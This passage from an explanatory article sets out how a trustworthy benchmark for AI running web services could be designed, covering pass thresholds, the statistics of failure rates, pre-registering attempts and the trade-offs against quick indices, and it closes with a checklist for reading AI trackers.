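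The answer becomes "yes" when one system, with the same settings throughout, looks after 60 different services for a month each without a serious failure in any part. A system with a true failure rate of 5% a month would have only a 4.6% chance of doing this. A system that failed once could still qualify if that were its only failure in 93 months in total, which would be about equally strong evidence.

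The condition applies to whole months because small risks add up. If each of the six parts had a serious failure in 4% of months, independently of the others, only 78% of months would be free of serious failures. Developers would also have to announce every attempt in advance and publish all the results. Otherwise, a developer whose system failed in 5% of months could try ten times and have a better than one in three chance of passing by luck.

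The limits in the table are judgements, so the page should also show whether the answer would change if they were twice or half as strict. *StoreBench* changes its weights but doesn't recalculate which models pass, because it set its pass marks for the normal weights.

### What the new page would lose

The page wouldn't help anyone compare fields, because "usually works" might describe very different levels of ability in web services and in bookkeeping. A government that wanted an overview would also need hundreds of such pages.

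It would also be slow and expensive, since testing one system takes 60 services, a month and a lot of skilled people's time. Artificial Analysis typically aims to test leading models within 24 hours of their release. By the time the web service page had a result, the developer might have released a newer model. A cheap index is therefore still useful for choosing which models to put through the longer test.

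The page would also have no headline score. The handbook describes a long argument between people who combine indicators into one number and people who prefer to keep them separate. The first group points out that a single number attracts journalists and, through them, policymakers. "AI restored the backups in 17 months out of 20" is unlikely to make the news, but someone who runs a booking site would learn more from it than from an index score of 58.

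### A checklist for readers

These questions work for any tracker:

- What exactly would count as "yes", and did the makers decide that before they saw the results?
- Does one model have all the scores, and could you use it with the same settings?
- When did someone last check the result, and is there a link to the evidence?
- If the page compares AI with people, who were they, and how much time did they have?
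- How does the model do on the part that matters most to you?
- Is the gap between two models larger than the uncertainty?
- Would the order change if you doubled the weight of one part?
- Do the old score and the new one come from the same version?
- Who pays for the page, who chose the tests, and could an outsider repeat the calculation?
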